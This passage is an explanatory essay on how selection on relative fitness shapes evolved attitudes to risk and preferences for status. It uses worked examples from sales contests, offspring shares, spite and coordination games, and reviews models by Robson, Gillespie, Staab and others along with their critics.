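# Selection on Relative Fitness and Evolved Preferences for Status and Risk-Taking

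## Rank, relative fitness and attitudes to risk

Natural selection favors types that leave more surviving offspring than their competitors. Since the 1970s, economists and evolutionary biologists have used this fact to explain how people behave when outcomes are uncertain and why so many care about their relative status. The two subjects are connected because a person who gains only by outranking someone has reason to take gambles that a person whose pay doesn't depend on rank would turn down.

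Suppose a saleswoman can count on 100 sales this month with her usual method. A new pitch would give her a one-in-four chance of 150 sales and otherwise bring in 30, an average of 60. If her firm pays $10 a sale, the new pitch costs her $400 on average, so she would need a strong taste for risk to try it. Now suppose the firm pays only a $1,000 prize to the month's top seller, and a colleague has already finished with 110 sales. Her usual method is certain to earn her nothing, while the new pitch gives her a one-in-four chance of the prize, so she should try it even if she has no taste for risk. If the colleague had finished with 90 sales, she should keep to her usual method, because it would be certain to win and the new pitch would win only one time in four.

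### How economists describe risk

Economists usually analyse such choices with expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Utility measures how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, and it need not rise in proportion to money.

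A gamble is fair when its average outcome equals the stake. For example, a woman can stake her entire wealth of $100 on a coin toss that returns $200 or nothing. If her utility is the square root of her wealth, keeping the money gives her a utility of 10 and the toss gives her about 7.07 on average, so she refuses. She would accept as little as $50 for certain instead of the toss. Her utility is concave, meaning each further dollar adds less than the one before. If her utility were the square of her wealth, keeping the money would give her 10,000 and the toss would give her 20,000 on average, so she would accept. That utility is convex, meaning each further dollar adds more than the one before. If her utility were proportional to her wealth, she would be indifferent.

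The sales contest fits the same scheme. The saleswoman's reward is zero until her sales pass her colleague's total, when it jumps to $1,000 and stays there however much more she sells. A graph of her reward against her sales is therefore roughly convex just below the jump and roughly concave just above it. As a result, the same person can gamble when she is slightly behind and play safe when she is slightly ahead. This pattern also appears in explanations of why households buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

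Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, studied changes that move probability from the middle of a distribution toward both ends without changing the average, which they called mean-preserving spreads. Suppose a sales method brings 80 or 120 sales with equal chances, and a coin toss then adds or removes 20. The result is 60 sales a quarter of the time, 100 half the time and 140 a quarter of the time, and the average is still 100. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that three ways of defining the riskier of two gambles are equivalent: it equals the other gamble plus noise like this coin toss, it can be reached from the other by a series of mean-preserving spreads, and no one with concave utility prefers it.

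Variance, the usual statistical measure of dispersion, is not equivalent to the other three. An investment that leaves $110 nine times in ten and $10 otherwise averages $100, as does one that leaves $89 nine times in ten and $199 otherwise. The second has the higher variance (1,089 against 900), yet the woman with square-root utility prefers it, with an expected utility of 9.90 against 9.76, because its rare outcome is a good one. Another risk-averse person, with no use for anything above $110, prefers the first. The ranking by spreads is partial and leaves pairs like this unranked.

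Someone competing for a single prize does not always benefit from more spread either, because all that matters is her chance of beating her rival's total. Against a colleague with 110 sales, the method that brings 80 or 120 sales wins half the time, while the version with the extra toss wins only a quarter of the time. Against a colleague with 130, the first method never wins, but the version with the extra toss still wins a quarter of the time.

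### Fitness, rank and shared luck

Biologists measure reproductive success in two main ways. Absolute fitness is the number of surviving offspring, or copies, that an individual or type leaves. Models generally use its expected value over one life cycle, as Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*. Relative fitness compares that output with what competitors leave. An individual with three surviving offspring has done well if its competitors average two, but poorly if they average four. A type's share of the population can therefore fall even while its numbers grow.

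Smith and colleagues point out a drawback of using relative fitness alone. The modeller sets population size independently of fitness, so average fitness can fall to any level without the population shrinking. A contest that cuts every competitor's offspring by the same proportion does not change their relative fitness, however large the cut.

A rank-dependent payoff depends on a competitor's place in an ordering and ignores the size of the gaps. The winner of a race takes the gold medal whether she wins by a hundredth of a second or by ten metres. Relative fitness, however, can depend on the size of the gaps. A type that leaves 3.1 offspring when its competitors leave 3.0 increases its share of the population only slightly in each generation.

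The effect of a gamble on a type's growth also depends on whether its members share their luck, even when each individual faces the same odds. Suppose each member has an equal chance of leaving one or three surviving offspring. If members' outcomes are independent, the risk is idiosyncratic. In a large population the outcomes average out to two offspring each, so the type doubles every generation and is about a thousand times as numerous after ten. If all members have the same outcome in a given generation, as they might in a drought, the risk is aggregate. A typical run of ten generations then contains five good and five bad, and the type multiplies by 243.

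Robson's (2001) survey of the field, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives the general rule, which is to take the logarithm of the average number of offspring in each environment and then average these logarithms across environments, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the shared risk yields growth by a factor of 1.73 per generation, compared with 2 for the separate risks.

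Robson borrows an extreme example from William Cooper and Robert Kaplan. Winters are snowy or clear with equal probability, and white animals survive only snowy winters while dark animals survive only clear ones. A type that is always white or always dark will eventually meet a winter that kills all its members. If each member instead turns white or dark at random with equal probability, about half of them survive every winter. Selection can therefore favour a kind of gambling even among animals that are not competing for rank, so risk-taking is not necessarily a sign of competition for status.

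The contrast between shared and separate risk depends on the model. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, report that it disappears in a continuous-time model where birth and death rates do not vary with age, and that it generally returns when they do. Separate risk can also eliminate a new type, because the type begins with few carriers and they may all die out before there are enough of them for individual luck to average out. Smith and colleagues review a result that a mutation with a small reproductive advantage has a chance of becoming established of roughly twice the advantage divided by the variance in offspring number. An advantage of 5 per cent thus gives a chance of about one in ten when the variance is one, and about one in twenty when it is two.

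### Preferences as inherited rules of choice

Selection can shape attitudes to risk only if something that offspring inherit affects how they choose. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, sets out the causal chain this literature relies on, in which individuals inherit preferences, preferences determine behaviour, and behaviour determines evolutionary success. An evolved preference in this sense is an inherited rule of choice, which an individual can follow without thinking about offspring. The rule need not fix one level of boldness for life, since "gamble when behind" could in principle be inherited as readily as "always gamble". Robson and Robalino argue that attitudes to risk may adjust to the environment the individual observes.

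Inherited tastes can serve organisms better than learning from their own offspring counts, because one lifetime holds too few births to learn from, while an inherited taste reflects the results of a great many ancestors' trials. Robson and Robalino illustrate this with a small calculation. Option A yields one offspring with probability one-third and two with probability two-thirds; option B reverses those odds. An individual who tries each option once, commits to whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on A only two-thirds of the time. An individual born with a preference for A always picks it. Excluding offspring from the trial, that individual averages 1.67 offspring and the experimenter 1.56. This difference compounds, so if the two types start in equal numbers, those born preferring A outnumber the experimenters by about four to one after twenty generations.

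People accordingly want food, warmth and sex, and their attitude to gambling with these goods should reflect how the goods affected the number of offspring their ancestors had. Suppose one unit of food supports two offspring, two units support three, and no food supports none. A sure unit then yields 2 offspring, while a coin toss between nothing and two units yields 1.5 on average, so selection favours individuals who refuse the fair gamble. Now suppose that a male with one unit of wealth attracts no mate and a male with two units fathers three children. The sure unit then yields no children, while the toss yields 1.5 on average. Selection favours the option with more offspring on average in both cases, and only the link between wealth and offspring has changed. Robson describes a similar 1979 model by Paul Rubin and Chris Paul, in which young, poor males have nothing to lose and much to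 gain by crossing a threshold of wealth.

The weak point of these models is their assumption that rules of choice are heritable. Robson conceded in 2001 that there was not yet much detailed evidence on how genes affect human behaviour, and his own growth rule assumes asexual inheritance. A good fit between a model and present behaviour does not show that the behaviour was inherited.

### Three claims about selection and status

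Writers on evolution and status often conflate three claims, though each can be true without the one after it: that selection depends on the relative fitness of types, that reproduction depends on rank, and that people want rank for its own sake.

Selection compares types almost by definition, but nothing about rank follows from this. White and dark animals, for example, compete for shares of the population, yet whether an animal survives the winter depends on its coat and the weather, not on how it ranks among other individuals.

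Whether reproduction depends on rank is an empirical question about each population. It does where a few males who outdo the rest father most of the young, but not where each pair raises as many young as its own foraging allows. Explaining gambling like the saleswoman's requires that reproduction depend on rank, along with some account of where the cut-off falls. Robson mentions two models of such dependence. In his own, a female chooses a male according to the share of his wealth that she would get. In the other, by Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer, males play a winner-take-all game with reproduction as the prize. Both models produce gamblers because males' success depends on how their wealth compares with that of other males.

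The claim that people want rank for its own sake is a claim about psychology, and it is hard to tell whether they want rank as an end or as a means. In a 1992 model by Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite, everyone has ordinary selfish preferences, but relative income affects whom a person can marry, so people strive for it without valuing it in itself. Robson contrasts this with a concern for status that evolution has "hard-wired". He thinks such a concern plausible, though he judged in 2001 that nobody had yet given it a definitive treatment. As long as rank brings other benefits, the two accounts can predict much the same behaviour. Their predictions differ when rank brings nothing else. For example, a person who values rank only as a means has no reason to pay for a higher place on a list that nobody else will see.

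Even a real desire for rank would not prove that rank once governed reproduction. In a 1998 model by Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, which Robson also describes, parents want their children to share their tastes, and the population can settle into a stable mixture of people who care about status and people who do not. Some comparisons that look like a concern for status also involve no other people. In experiments on monkeys by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, many neurons in one region of the frontal cortex responded more strongly to whichever of two rewards the animal preferred, so a middling reward had a stronger effect beside a poor one than beside a good one. A person might similarly enjoy a pay rise because the new salary is higher than last year's, without thinking about what colleagues earn.

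### What each kind of evidence can establish

The claims differ, so different evidence bears on them. A model can show that winner-take-all mating would favour risk-takers if the model's assumptions held, but not whether any human population ever mated that way. A model can also predict the right direction of an effect but the wrong size. Robson remarks that the simple models of male competition seem to exaggerate the difference in risk aversion between the sexes.

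Experiments show what people do now, under stakes and rules that the experimenter controls. Robson and Robalino describe laboratory work by Ryan Oprea and Robalino (2024) in which subjects distinguished between risks they shared with the others present and risks each ran alone. The evolutionary model had predicted greater aversion to shared risk, and Robson and Robalino know of no earlier theory that did so in quite that form, which counts in the model's favour. But people may have learned to dislike shared losses during their own lives, and an experiment on adults cannot easily rule that out. Field data on professional competitors involve real careers and real money, but researchers cannot control who is ahead. In surveys, researchers can ask people directly whether a neighbour's income bothers them, though answers about satisfaction are only indirect evidence of how people would choose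 between gambles.

If demographic records show that a few men fathered most of a generation's children, the reason may have been rank, but it may also have been age, luck or an epidemic that spared one village. To connect such a record with risk-taking, a researcher also needs to know whether the men with large families had taken risks, and how many men who took the same risks died childless.

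## When selection on shares differs from selection on numbers

Two types can leave the same number of offspring on average and still fare differently under natural selection, because selection changes each type's share of the population. Suppose each member of one type leaves w₁ surviving offspring on average and each member of the other leaves w₂. If the first type makes up a proportion p of the parents, its share of the next generation is

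p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₂)

The numerator is the first type's offspring and the denominator is all offspring. Because w₁ appears in both, each further increase in it adds less to the share. For example, if the types start equal in number and w₂ is 1, raising w₁ from 0 to 1 raises the first type's share from 0 to 50 per cent, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only another 17 percentage points. The slope of the share with respect to w₁ is p(1 − p)w₂ divided by the square of the denominator. It is always positive but falls as w₁ rises, so the share is a concave function of the type's own output.

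Now suppose one type gambles. Of 200 parents, 100 belong to a steady type and always leave one offspring each. The other 100 belong to a risky type, whose members all leave 1.5 in a good generation and all leave 0.5 in a bad one, with equal chances. (Doubling every figure would make the offspring whole and leave the shares unchanged.)

| Generation | Risky offspring | Steady offspring | Total | Risky type's share |
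|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 100 | 250 | 60% |
| Bad | 50 | 100 | 150 | 33.3% |
| Average | 100 | 100 | 200 | 46.7% |

The risky type leaves as many offspring on average as the steady type, yet its expected share of the population falls from 50 to about 46.7 per cent. The steady type's share rises by the same amount, though it leaves no extra offspring. This happens because the risky type has its extra offspring when the population is large, so each one adds less to its share than each missing offspring subtracts when the population is small.

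### Where the aversion to risk comes from

Investors and natural selection both tend to favor a high average return with a low variance. Investors are cautious because their utility is concave, but genes have no utility, so it is less obvious why selection disfavors variance. *Absolute Fitness, Relative Fitness, and Utility* (Orr, 2007) explains this with the curve just described. Absolute fitness corresponds to the investor's money and relative fitness to her utility, because each further offspring adds less to relative fitness than the one before. Orr later studied investors' relative wealth with Andrew Lo and Ruixun Zhang.

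Orr described his answer as essentially the same as an earlier one. In *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, Frank (2011) credits the idea of diminishing returns in relative success to John Gillespie and to a paper by Frank and Montgomery Slatkin.

The curve is concave at every point, so by Rothschild and Stiglitz's result on riskier gambles, any mean-preserving spread in a type's output lowers its expected share, provided the added luck is unrelated to how its rivals fare.

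### Rare types and repeated gambles

The penalty depends on how common the risky type is. If it makes up only 1 per cent of the population, its share becomes 1.493 per cent after a good generation and 0.503 per cent after a bad one. The average is 0.9975 per cent, so the type loses one four-hundredth of its share on average, compared with one-fifteenth when it made up half the population. A rare type's offspring barely change the total population, so its share is almost proportional to the number of offspring it leaves.

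However, rarity does not protect the type if it repeats the gamble for many generations. Each generation multiplies the ratio of risky to steady individuals by w₁/w₂, whatever the ratio was before. This factor is 1.5 in good generations and 0.5 in bad ones, so one good and one bad generation together reduce the ratio by a quarter. After five of each, a type that began at 1 per cent is down to about 0.24 per cent.

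The average ratio across all possible histories does not fall, because large rises in a few very lucky histories offset the falls in the others. But in about 83 per cent of histories, the type's ratio is lower after ten generations than at the start. Sinn (2003) proves in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* that, in the long run, a population that chooses by any rule other than maximizing expected logarithmic utility will almost certainly disappear relative to one that follows that rule.

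The amount of caution this calls for depends on how much reproduction is at stake. In *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, Fan, Tao and Li (2022) let a gamble determine only part of an individual's reproduction, with the rest guaranteed. Suppose a shared gamble yields 1.52 or 0.52 with equal chances, an average of 1.02, while the safe option always yields 1. If all reproduction depends on the gamble, its long-run growth factor is 0.89 per generation and the gamblers' share of the population shrinks. If only a tenth depends on it, the outcomes are 1.052 and 0.952, the growth factor is just above 1, and the gamblers slowly take over. Variance falls with the square of the stakes while the gain in the average falls only in proportion, so selection is close to risk-neutral when the stakes are small.

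### Independent luck in small populations

In all these examples, members of the risky type had good and bad generations together. If each member's risk is independent instead and the population is large, the penalty disappears and the risky type's share stays at 50 per cent.

In a small population, individual luck does not average out completely. With 100 risky parents, the type's average output typically differs from 1 by about 0.05, which reduces its expected share from 50 to about 49.97 per cent. In the 1970s, Gillespie approximated this effect by taking a type's effective fitness to be its mean number of offspring minus the variance divided by N, the size of the whole population. Here the variance is 0.25 and N is 200, so the risky type's effective fitness is reduced by 0.00125 offspring.

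Earlier models missed this penalty because they assumed each generation was drawn from an infinite pool of gametes (eggs and sperm), in which the luck of individual parents had already averaged out. In *Natural Selection for within-Generation Variance in Offspring Number II. Discrete Haploid Models*, Gillespie (1975) instead let the random number of offspring per parent determine the pool, and selection against variance appeared. In *Natural Selection on Fecundity Variance in Subdivided Populations*, Lehmann and Balloux (2007) suggest that biologists largely ignored the idea because they assumed natural populations were large.

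The penalty can nevertheless reverse the outcome of selection when the difference in averages is small. Shpak notes in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number* that larger populations favor a type with a higher mean and a higher variance. For example, a type that averages 1.01 offspring with a variance of 1 has an effective fitness of 0.99 in a population of 50, so it loses to a type that always leaves one offspring. In a population of 200, its effective fitness is 1.005, so selection favors it instead.

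Frank shows that the penalty on shared luck and Gillespie's penalty are the same effect. Both depend on the variance of the type's average output, which equals the variance of an individual's output multiplied by the correlation between two randomly picked members. If all members share their luck, the correlation is one and the penalty is large. If their luck is independent, the correlation comes only from the chance of picking the same member twice, and the penalty shrinks to Gillespie's.

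A small amount of shared luck can therefore matter more than population size. For a type that makes up half of a very large population, a 1 per cent correlation in luck imposes the same penalty as independent luck in a population of 200.

Local competition also preserves the penalty. Suppose a species lives in many separate patches, each with its own weather and room for a fixed number of adults. Steady individuals leave one offspring each, while risky ones leave 1.21 in patches with good weather and 0.81 in the rest, an average of 1.01. If all the offspring competed in one common pool, the weather would average out across patches and the risky type would take over.

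When offspring compete only within their own patch, the risky type's extra offspring in a good patch mostly displace other risky individuals once the type is common there. The risky type spreads while it is rare and stops increasing at about 25 per cent of the population, according to Frank's formula.

### Simulations of small groups

Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, simulated this kind of selection to ask whether life in small groups could have made humans cautious. Each agent inherited a probability of winning a single gamble. The prize was one divided by that probability, so the average payoff was always 1. For example, an agent with a probability of 0.5 had an even chance of winning 2, while an agent with 0.1 had one chance in ten of winning 10. Agents then reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and 1 per cent of offspring received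 a new probability at random.

If selection favored neither caution nor risk-taking, the inherited number should have averaged 0.5 after many generations. In populations of 100 it averaged 0.69 across 1,000 runs, so caution had evolved. In populations of 5,000 or 10,000 the preference for caution was weak or absent. Hintze and colleagues then divided about 16,000 agents into 128 groups of 128, and caution evolved again even when many agents moved between groups in every generation. Adding a guaranteed payoff to the gamble or repeating the gamble many times in one lifetime weakened the preference.

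The simulations support the direction of the effect in Gillespie's theory, but an effect about half as strong as his formula predicts fitted the results best. Outcomes varied widely between runs, and some populations of 100 ended with very risky strategies.

The population size at which caution disappeared probably depends on the simulation's mutation rate. In a population of 10,000, the penalty on an even chance of a payoff of 2 is only 0.01 per cent, while mutation replaces 1 per cent of strategies at random in every generation. With rarer mutation and more time, some caution might have evolved in larger populations too.

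Hintze and colleagues connect their result with estimates that humans lived in groups of about 150 for much of their history. How well the result applies to those groups depends on how they competed. In the simulation every group stayed the same size, so a group whose members all had bad luck contributed as many adults to the next generation as one whose members all had good luck. Success was therefore purely relative within each group. *Eco-evolutionary "fitness" in 3 dimensions* (2014) observes that classic evolutionary models have generally treated success as relative, while ecological models have concentrated on absolute competition to grow faster or use resources more efficiently. If lucky human groups grew and sent out more settlers than unlucky ones, luck would have averaged out over a larger population and selection for caution would have been weaker.

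The simulations also cannot show that caution about reproduction carries over to choices about money. Hintze and colleagues assume that the same genes influence both, but accept that experience also shapes people's attitudes to risk.

### Gaining share by harming rivals

A type's share rises when its own output rises or its rivals' output falls. An individual can therefore increase its share by harming others, even if doing so lowers its own output somewhat, a behavior biologists call spite.

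Suppose every member of a population would leave 10 offspring, but one of them can give up 1 of its own to deprive a single rival of 3. In a population of three, the spiteful individual leaves 9 offspring while its rivals leave 10 and 7, so it leaves more than their average of 8.5. In a population of eleven, it still leaves 9, but its ten rivals average 9.7. Spite increases an individual's share of the offspring only if the harm to the rival exceeds the individual's own loss multiplied by the number of rivals, because all the uninjured rivals also gain share from that loss.

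An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Biologists had usually defined it for infinite populations, where one individual's actions do not affect the average of the rest. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition to finite populations. The general result was that individuals following a stable strategy act partly to reduce their competitors' payoffs, and do so more strongly in smaller populations.

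According to *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, this happens because individuals in a finite population meet their own type at a rate slightly below its overall frequency. No individual can be its own victim, so a lone spiteful individual never suffers from spite, while each of the others might.

A raffle for a $100 prize shows how spite changes behaviour in a contest. Two players buy tickets, and each player's chance of winning equals her share of the tickets. If each cares only about her own money, both spend $25 and gain $25 on average. Neither can gain more by changing her spending alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. If one player raises her spending to $50, her average gain drops to about $17, but her rival's drops to about $8, which puts her ahead. If later players copy whoever did better, spending rises until both spend $50 and neither gains anything on average.

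*Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* studies contests that players must pay to enter. It finds that players enter more often and exert more effort under Schaffer's concept than in Nash equilibrium, and that their combined costs can exceed the value of the prize. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply Schaffer's concept to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries. They find that the players reject some peaceful divisions of resources that they would accept in Nash equilibrium, and fight instead.

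Spite can evolve even in a large population. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, point out that the standard equation for evolving shares rules spite out because it compares each type's payoff with the average of the whole population. They replace it with an equation in which selection depends on local outcomes.

### When the distinction matters

Selection on shares and selection on numbers have almost the same result in a large population where individuals have independent luck, compete widely and reproduce in proportion to their success. Both favor the type with the higher average success, and a gamble's variance and its effect on any single rival hardly matter. The results can differ when competitors are few or local, or when members of a type share their luck. Frank makes a similar distinction in economics, where a firm can nearly ignore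 its own effect on the total if it has a small part of the market, but not if it is dominant.

None of these differences favors accepting a fair gamble. Selection acts against variance when luck is shared or numbers are small, and it can favor spite that involves no risk. Being compared with others is therefore not enough to explain gambling, and the share equation on its own implies that selection favors caution.

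Gambling becomes worthwhile when reproduction also depends on rank. Suppose that in a large population, each member of the steady half gathers one unit of food, while each member of the risky half independently gathers either 1.5 or 0.5 units with equal probability. If offspring are proportional to food, the two types keep equal shares. If only the best-fed quarter of the population breeds, every parent is a lucky risk-taker, and the risky type goes from half the population to all of it in one generation. Winner-take-all reproduction is the extreme case of rank dependence. The same share equation applies under both rules, and the risky type's advantage comes from the rule that turns food into offspring.

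## Why selection might produce a taste for rank

Even where reproduction depends on rank, selection need not produce people who want rank for its own sake. A man who wants food, mates and safety, and who sees that high-ranking men get more of all three, will try to rise anyway. An inborn taste for rank helps only if people cannot work out the benefits of rank for themselves.

Robson compares inborn tastes to the scores in the chess program Deep Blue. The program could search only a limited number of moves ahead, so it had to score the positions it reached. Such scores can summarize how often each advantage led to a win in past games. Rank may be a similar advantage, and a taste for it could spread if rank helped in enough past generations.

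Postlewaite (1997), in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, uses animal hierarchies to argue that selection might produce a taste for rank. In many species males fight for rank, and the winners get better access to food and mates. A female who chooses a high-ranking male gains a strong protector and, if fighting ability is heritable, high-ranking sons. Selection then favors females who notice rank and males who seek it. Humans could have kept this taste long after conditions changed.

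Postlewaite doubts, however, that evolution also determined which traits or achievements confer rank. Evolution could plausibly have produced an inborn response to strength or speed, but not to university degrees. If people admire degrees as a sign of intelligence, degrees should earn less admiration in a society whose cleverest people choose military careers. A useful theory therefore has to explain which comparisons matter and why. Economists have proposed several mechanisms that predict different behaviour.

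### Competition for mates

In Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite's 1992 model of marriage, relative wealth matters because partners share what they own and nobody can buy a richer partner at a fixed price.

*Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth into Economic Models* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1995) gives a simpler version in which men have fixed fortunes and women choose how hard to work. The richest woman marries the richest man, the second richest woman marries the second richest man, and so on. A woman who works a little harder therefore gets both the extra output and a slightly richer husband.

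In one case of the worked example, every woman works twice as hard as she would if all men were equally rich. If all the women halved their effort, each would still marry the same man. If one woman in the middle of the ranking becomes 10 per cent more productive, she works 10 per cent harder, but if all the women do, each works only about 3 per cent harder, because their outputs spread out and it takes more work to pass a rival.

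Cole and colleagues model conspicuous consumption as the visible destruction of wealth, which women use to prove how rich they are when men cannot observe their wealth. In their example, the richest woman destroys 43 per cent of her wealth if she has 2.7 times as much as the poorest, but only 32 per cent if she has 7.4 times as much, because her rivals are further behind. People whose wealth is already known have no reason to do this, so the newly rich should display more than old families.

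The model is about consumption, but Robson thinks it lends itself well to a biological interpretation. It predicts hard work and display but contains no gambles. In the effort example, a husband's fortune rises linearly with his wife's output, so a small fair gamble would leave her average match unchanged. Gambling would help her only if a gain in wealth improved her match by more than an equal loss worsened it.

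This explanation implies that people should stop caring about relative wealth if all potential partners are equally rich, or if wealth no longer affects whom they can marry. Postlewaite describes an aristocratic society in which men inherit their rank regardless of wealth, and the highest-ranking men marry the richest women. If a couple breaks this marriage rule, their sons drop to the lowest rank. Families there have less reason to save, because a larger fortune does not raise a son's rank. If they still cared as much as other people about being richer than their neighbours, competition for mates would be a poor explanation, unless the concern were an inborn taste left over from earlier conditions.

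### Other people's consumption as information

*Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects* (Samuelson, 2004) presents a model in which, even without competition, selection builds comparisons with others into preferences to make up for what individuals do not know about their environment.

For example, suppose a woman can gather 6 kilograms of berries near home or walk to the hills, where she will find either 10 kilograms or nothing. Half of all years are good years in the hills, when her chance of finding berries there is 80 per cent. In the other years it is 20 per cent. If she knows nothing about the current year, the hills offer 5 kilograms on average, so she should stay near home. If she sees a neighbour return from the hills with a full basket, the probability that the year is good rises to 80 per cent and the average yield in the hills rises to 6.8 kilograms, so she should go.

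A woman who could do this calculation would need only a taste for food. One who could not might do nearly as well if she had inherited a dislike of having less than her neighbour, because she would then go to the hills in the right years. She would appear envious, but the feeling would be useful only because she could learn something from her neighbour's basket.

The mechanism therefore predicts imitation. It can lead her to take a risk, as it does here, but only if others have done well by taking it. Her neighbour's success should stop affecting her choice once she knows for certain what the hills contain. She gains nothing from outranking others, so she has no reason to spoil her neighbour's berries, whereas a woman competing for a husband might gain by making a rival poorer.

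### Satisfaction with limited sensitivity

Comparison may also help people tell good options from bad. Robson compares this to using a voltmeter, which gives a useful reading only if its range suits the voltage. The needle hardly moves if the range is too high and jumps to the top if it is too low. If people can feel only a limited number of levels of satisfaction, those feelings also work best when scaled to the rewards on offer. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker developed the same idea in a 2007 model of happiness.

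Suppose a forager choosing between two bushes can sense only whether each one's yield is above or below some cut-off. If both yields fall on the same side, she chooses at random and picks the worse one half the time. With the cut-off at the median yield, both fall on the same side half the time, so she chooses wrongly in a quarter of cases. If only a tenth of bushes exceed the cut-off, she chooses wrongly in 41 per cent of cases. If a drought pushes every yield below the cut-off, she chooses wrongly half the time until the cut-off moves down.

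She makes fewer errors with more levels. With nine cut-offs that put a tenth of bushes in each interval, she is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Robson shows that as finer discrimination becomes easier, choices approach those of a person with an absolute scale.

Other people matter here only as a guide to what is available, and a person's own past can be an equally good guide. Robson cites an experiment by David Zeaman in which rats running for a reward compared it with their own earlier rewards. Rats switched from a small reward to a large one ran faster than if the reward had always been large, and rats switched from a large reward to a small one ran more slowly than if it had always been small.

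Rescaling changes how good an outcome feels without changing which outcome is better, so it predicts neither gambling nor imitation. A person who gambled to maximize average satisfaction might take risks just below her cut-off, but Robson's forager faces no gambles, because both yields are settled before she chooses. If this explanation is right, people should react to changes in their own rewards even when no one else is present. A neighbour's new wealth should also matter less as they get used to it, whereas competition for mates would give them no reason to do so.

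The idea is prominent in recent work. *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson 2011) covers status and relative consumption as well as risk and impatience. Robson and Samuelson also have a book of the same name, announced for the end of September 2026. It has three chapters on utility that adapts to circumstances and one on utility as felt pleasure. No chapter title mentions status or relative consumption, though the chapters on adaptation may well discuss them.

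### Deciding who gives way

Staab's *The Evolution of Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games* (2020) derives gambling from the need to avoid conflict. Suppose two hunters gain nothing unless one leads and the other follows, in which case the leader gains 3 and the follower 1. If nothing distinguishes them, the only stable strategy is for each to lead with a probability of three-quarters. They then coordinate in only three hunts out of eight and gain 0.75 each on average. If the hunter with less food always follows, the average gain rises to 2, and even the lowest-ranking hunter gets 1.

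Hunters with equal amounts of food cannot use this rule, so they have a reason to make themselves unequal. Suppose everyone has 100 units of food, and a hunter's fitness equals the square root of her food, plus her average gain from hunting. Everyone's fitness is then 10.75. Because the square root is concave, a fair gamble over food alone lowers expected fitness, but if one hunter stakes one unit on a coin toss, the loss is only about 0.0001. She then has more or less food than everyone else, and if everyone follows the rule, her average gain from hunting becomes 3 or 1. Her expected fitness rises to about 12.

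A small group of gamblers also does better when everyone else ignores differences in food, because its members can coordinate. Gambling therefore spreads, and Staab proves that it continues until no appreciable group of hunters has exactly the same amount of food. In this example, hunters end up with between about 43 and 135 units of food, and their average fitness is about 11.9. The poorest hunter's fitness falls to 7.5, but Staab shows that gambling always raises total fitness.

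This mechanism produces both gambling and a preference for rank, even though everyone starts equal and extra food has diminishing value. However, it works only if there is no easier way to decide who leads. Animals sometimes use body size or who arrived first, and people could draw lots. If such a method made people stop gambling for position, that would support Staab's explanation, since competition for mates would continue however they picked a leader. Staab also focuses on the case where the richer hunter leads. A convention in which the richer hunter follows may be just as stable, so the model does not fully explain why having more should mean ranking higher.

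A visible concern for status might also help in conflicts by making threats credible. If rivals know that a man cares too much about rank ever to back down, they may give way, and he gains even if his preference would lead him into damaging fights. But *Recent Developments in Evolution* points out that a mimic who only appeared to have this preference would do better still, because rivals would defer to him too and he could back down whenever fighting was not worthwhile. This explanation therefore also needs a reason why people cannot fake the preference.

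### Objections to evolutionary derivations

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen criticizes the way Robson derives preferences from problems that human ancestors supposedly faced. One is the two-armed bandit, in which an individual chooses repeatedly between two gambles with unknown odds. Vromen finds it hard to believe that this was a pressing problem more than twenty thousand years ago and complains that Robson offers no evidence that it was. He suggests that Robson chose such problems because they are mathematically tractable. He also objects that Robson's arguments leave out culture, which can change preferences without genetic change.

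Vromen rejects the common objection that using economic theory to justify economic assumptions is circular. Robson uses the theory to predict which types would leave the most offspring, and the answer could have been a type that does not act rationally on its preferences. Vromen thinks Robson's arguments for his conclusions are inadequate, but allows that the conclusions may turn out to be right.

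Foraging animals face a version of the bandit problem when they choose between places whose yields they do not know. Robson cites an experiment in which great tits faced a two-armed bandit. The birds gave up some food early on to learn which option was better and came within 5 per cent of the highest possible average payoff. This makes the problem less artificial than Vromen suggests, but it does not show that the problem shaped human tastes.

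Koliofotis (2021), in *Evolutionary Explanations in Economics*, argues that many evolutionary models in economics are incomplete because they neglect historical evidence and the psychological mechanisms through which genes affect behaviour. His main example is the claim that conspicuous consumption evolved as a way for men to attract mates. He finds that the claim does not fit well with what is known about ancestral environments and proposes that people learn the habit from others. If so, conspicuous consumption is weak evidence for an inherited mating strategy.

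The best reply is that successful new predictions can support a model even if it simplifies the past. Robson argues that general and complete models are less open to the charge of being "just-so" stories, meaning explanations invented to fit one fact. His theory of risk has some support of this kind, from the laboratory finding that people distinguish shared from separate risks. The theories of status are harder to support this way. All of them were built to explain the familiar fact that people mind having less than others, so that fact is not evidence for one over another. Even evidence of imitation would not settle the matter in favor of Samuelson's theory, since Koliofotis's account of social learning also predicts imitation.

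## Buying insurance and lottery tickets when wealth brings rank

Many households spend a little money on home insurance to avoid a rare large loss, and also spend a little on lottery tickets for a small chance of a large gain. A household whose utility was concave at every level of wealth would refuse the ticket, and one whose utility was convex at every level would refuse the insurance. Alfred Marshall assumed that utility was concave, and gave up on explaining such choices as attempts to maximize it.

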